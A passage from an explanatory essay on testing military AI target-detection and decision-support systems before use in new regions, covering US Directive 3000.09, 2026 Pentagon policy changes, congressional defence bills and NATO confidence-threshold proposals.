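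That is a good reason to give the newly arrived analysts the same test. If they got 75 of the 100 images right and the detector got 90, switching the detector off would hardly be the cautious choice. The types of error would still matter, since the detector might score higher overall but mislabel every ambulance. A software fault can also affect every unit at once, whereas analysts working separately are more likely to make different mistakes.

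### US and allied rules in late 2026

US policy did not require a local test of this kind for decision support. Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

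The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapons are exempt, as the Department of Defense explained in 2023. It also requires a new review for a variant of an approved weapon if the intended operating environment is substantially different. Pentagon policy does not require a new review of software that recommends targets when the operating environment changes.

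The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Sen. Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, warning of the risks if the revision shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked about protections for targeting recommendations from decision support systems. In August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

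Other Pentagon documents encourage faster use of AI. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, published in January, includes a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In April the military revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

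Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent operational test office by two-thirds. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the same office more to do, requiring it to ensure that covered systems work in "realistic operational environments". The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, much as the CSET proposal recommends. A separate team, set up under the 2026 defence act, is to develop a standard way to assess AI models.

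The House passed its own version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's draft in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill. Even the Senate's draft, as Liang describes it, does not require a new test each time a system moves to another region.

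Allied and international rules are similarly general. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for well-defined uses and for testing within them throughout a system's life, but they set no procedure for moving a system to a new region. NATO officials told Kreps that, in practice, member states apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules. Two allies could therefore receive the same detection with the same confidence score, and one might act on it while the other waited for a person to review it.

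Kreps proposes that allies share confidence thresholds. They could act immediately on a high-confidence identification, while a person would review a medium-confidence one and a low-confidence one would require more information. This would make allies more consistent, but in an unfamiliar region, where the scores may be badly calibrated, they could all make the same mistakes. Kreps also wants every recommendation to include the time, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. If it also included the place and season of the model's last test, an ally could see whether any local evidence supported the score.
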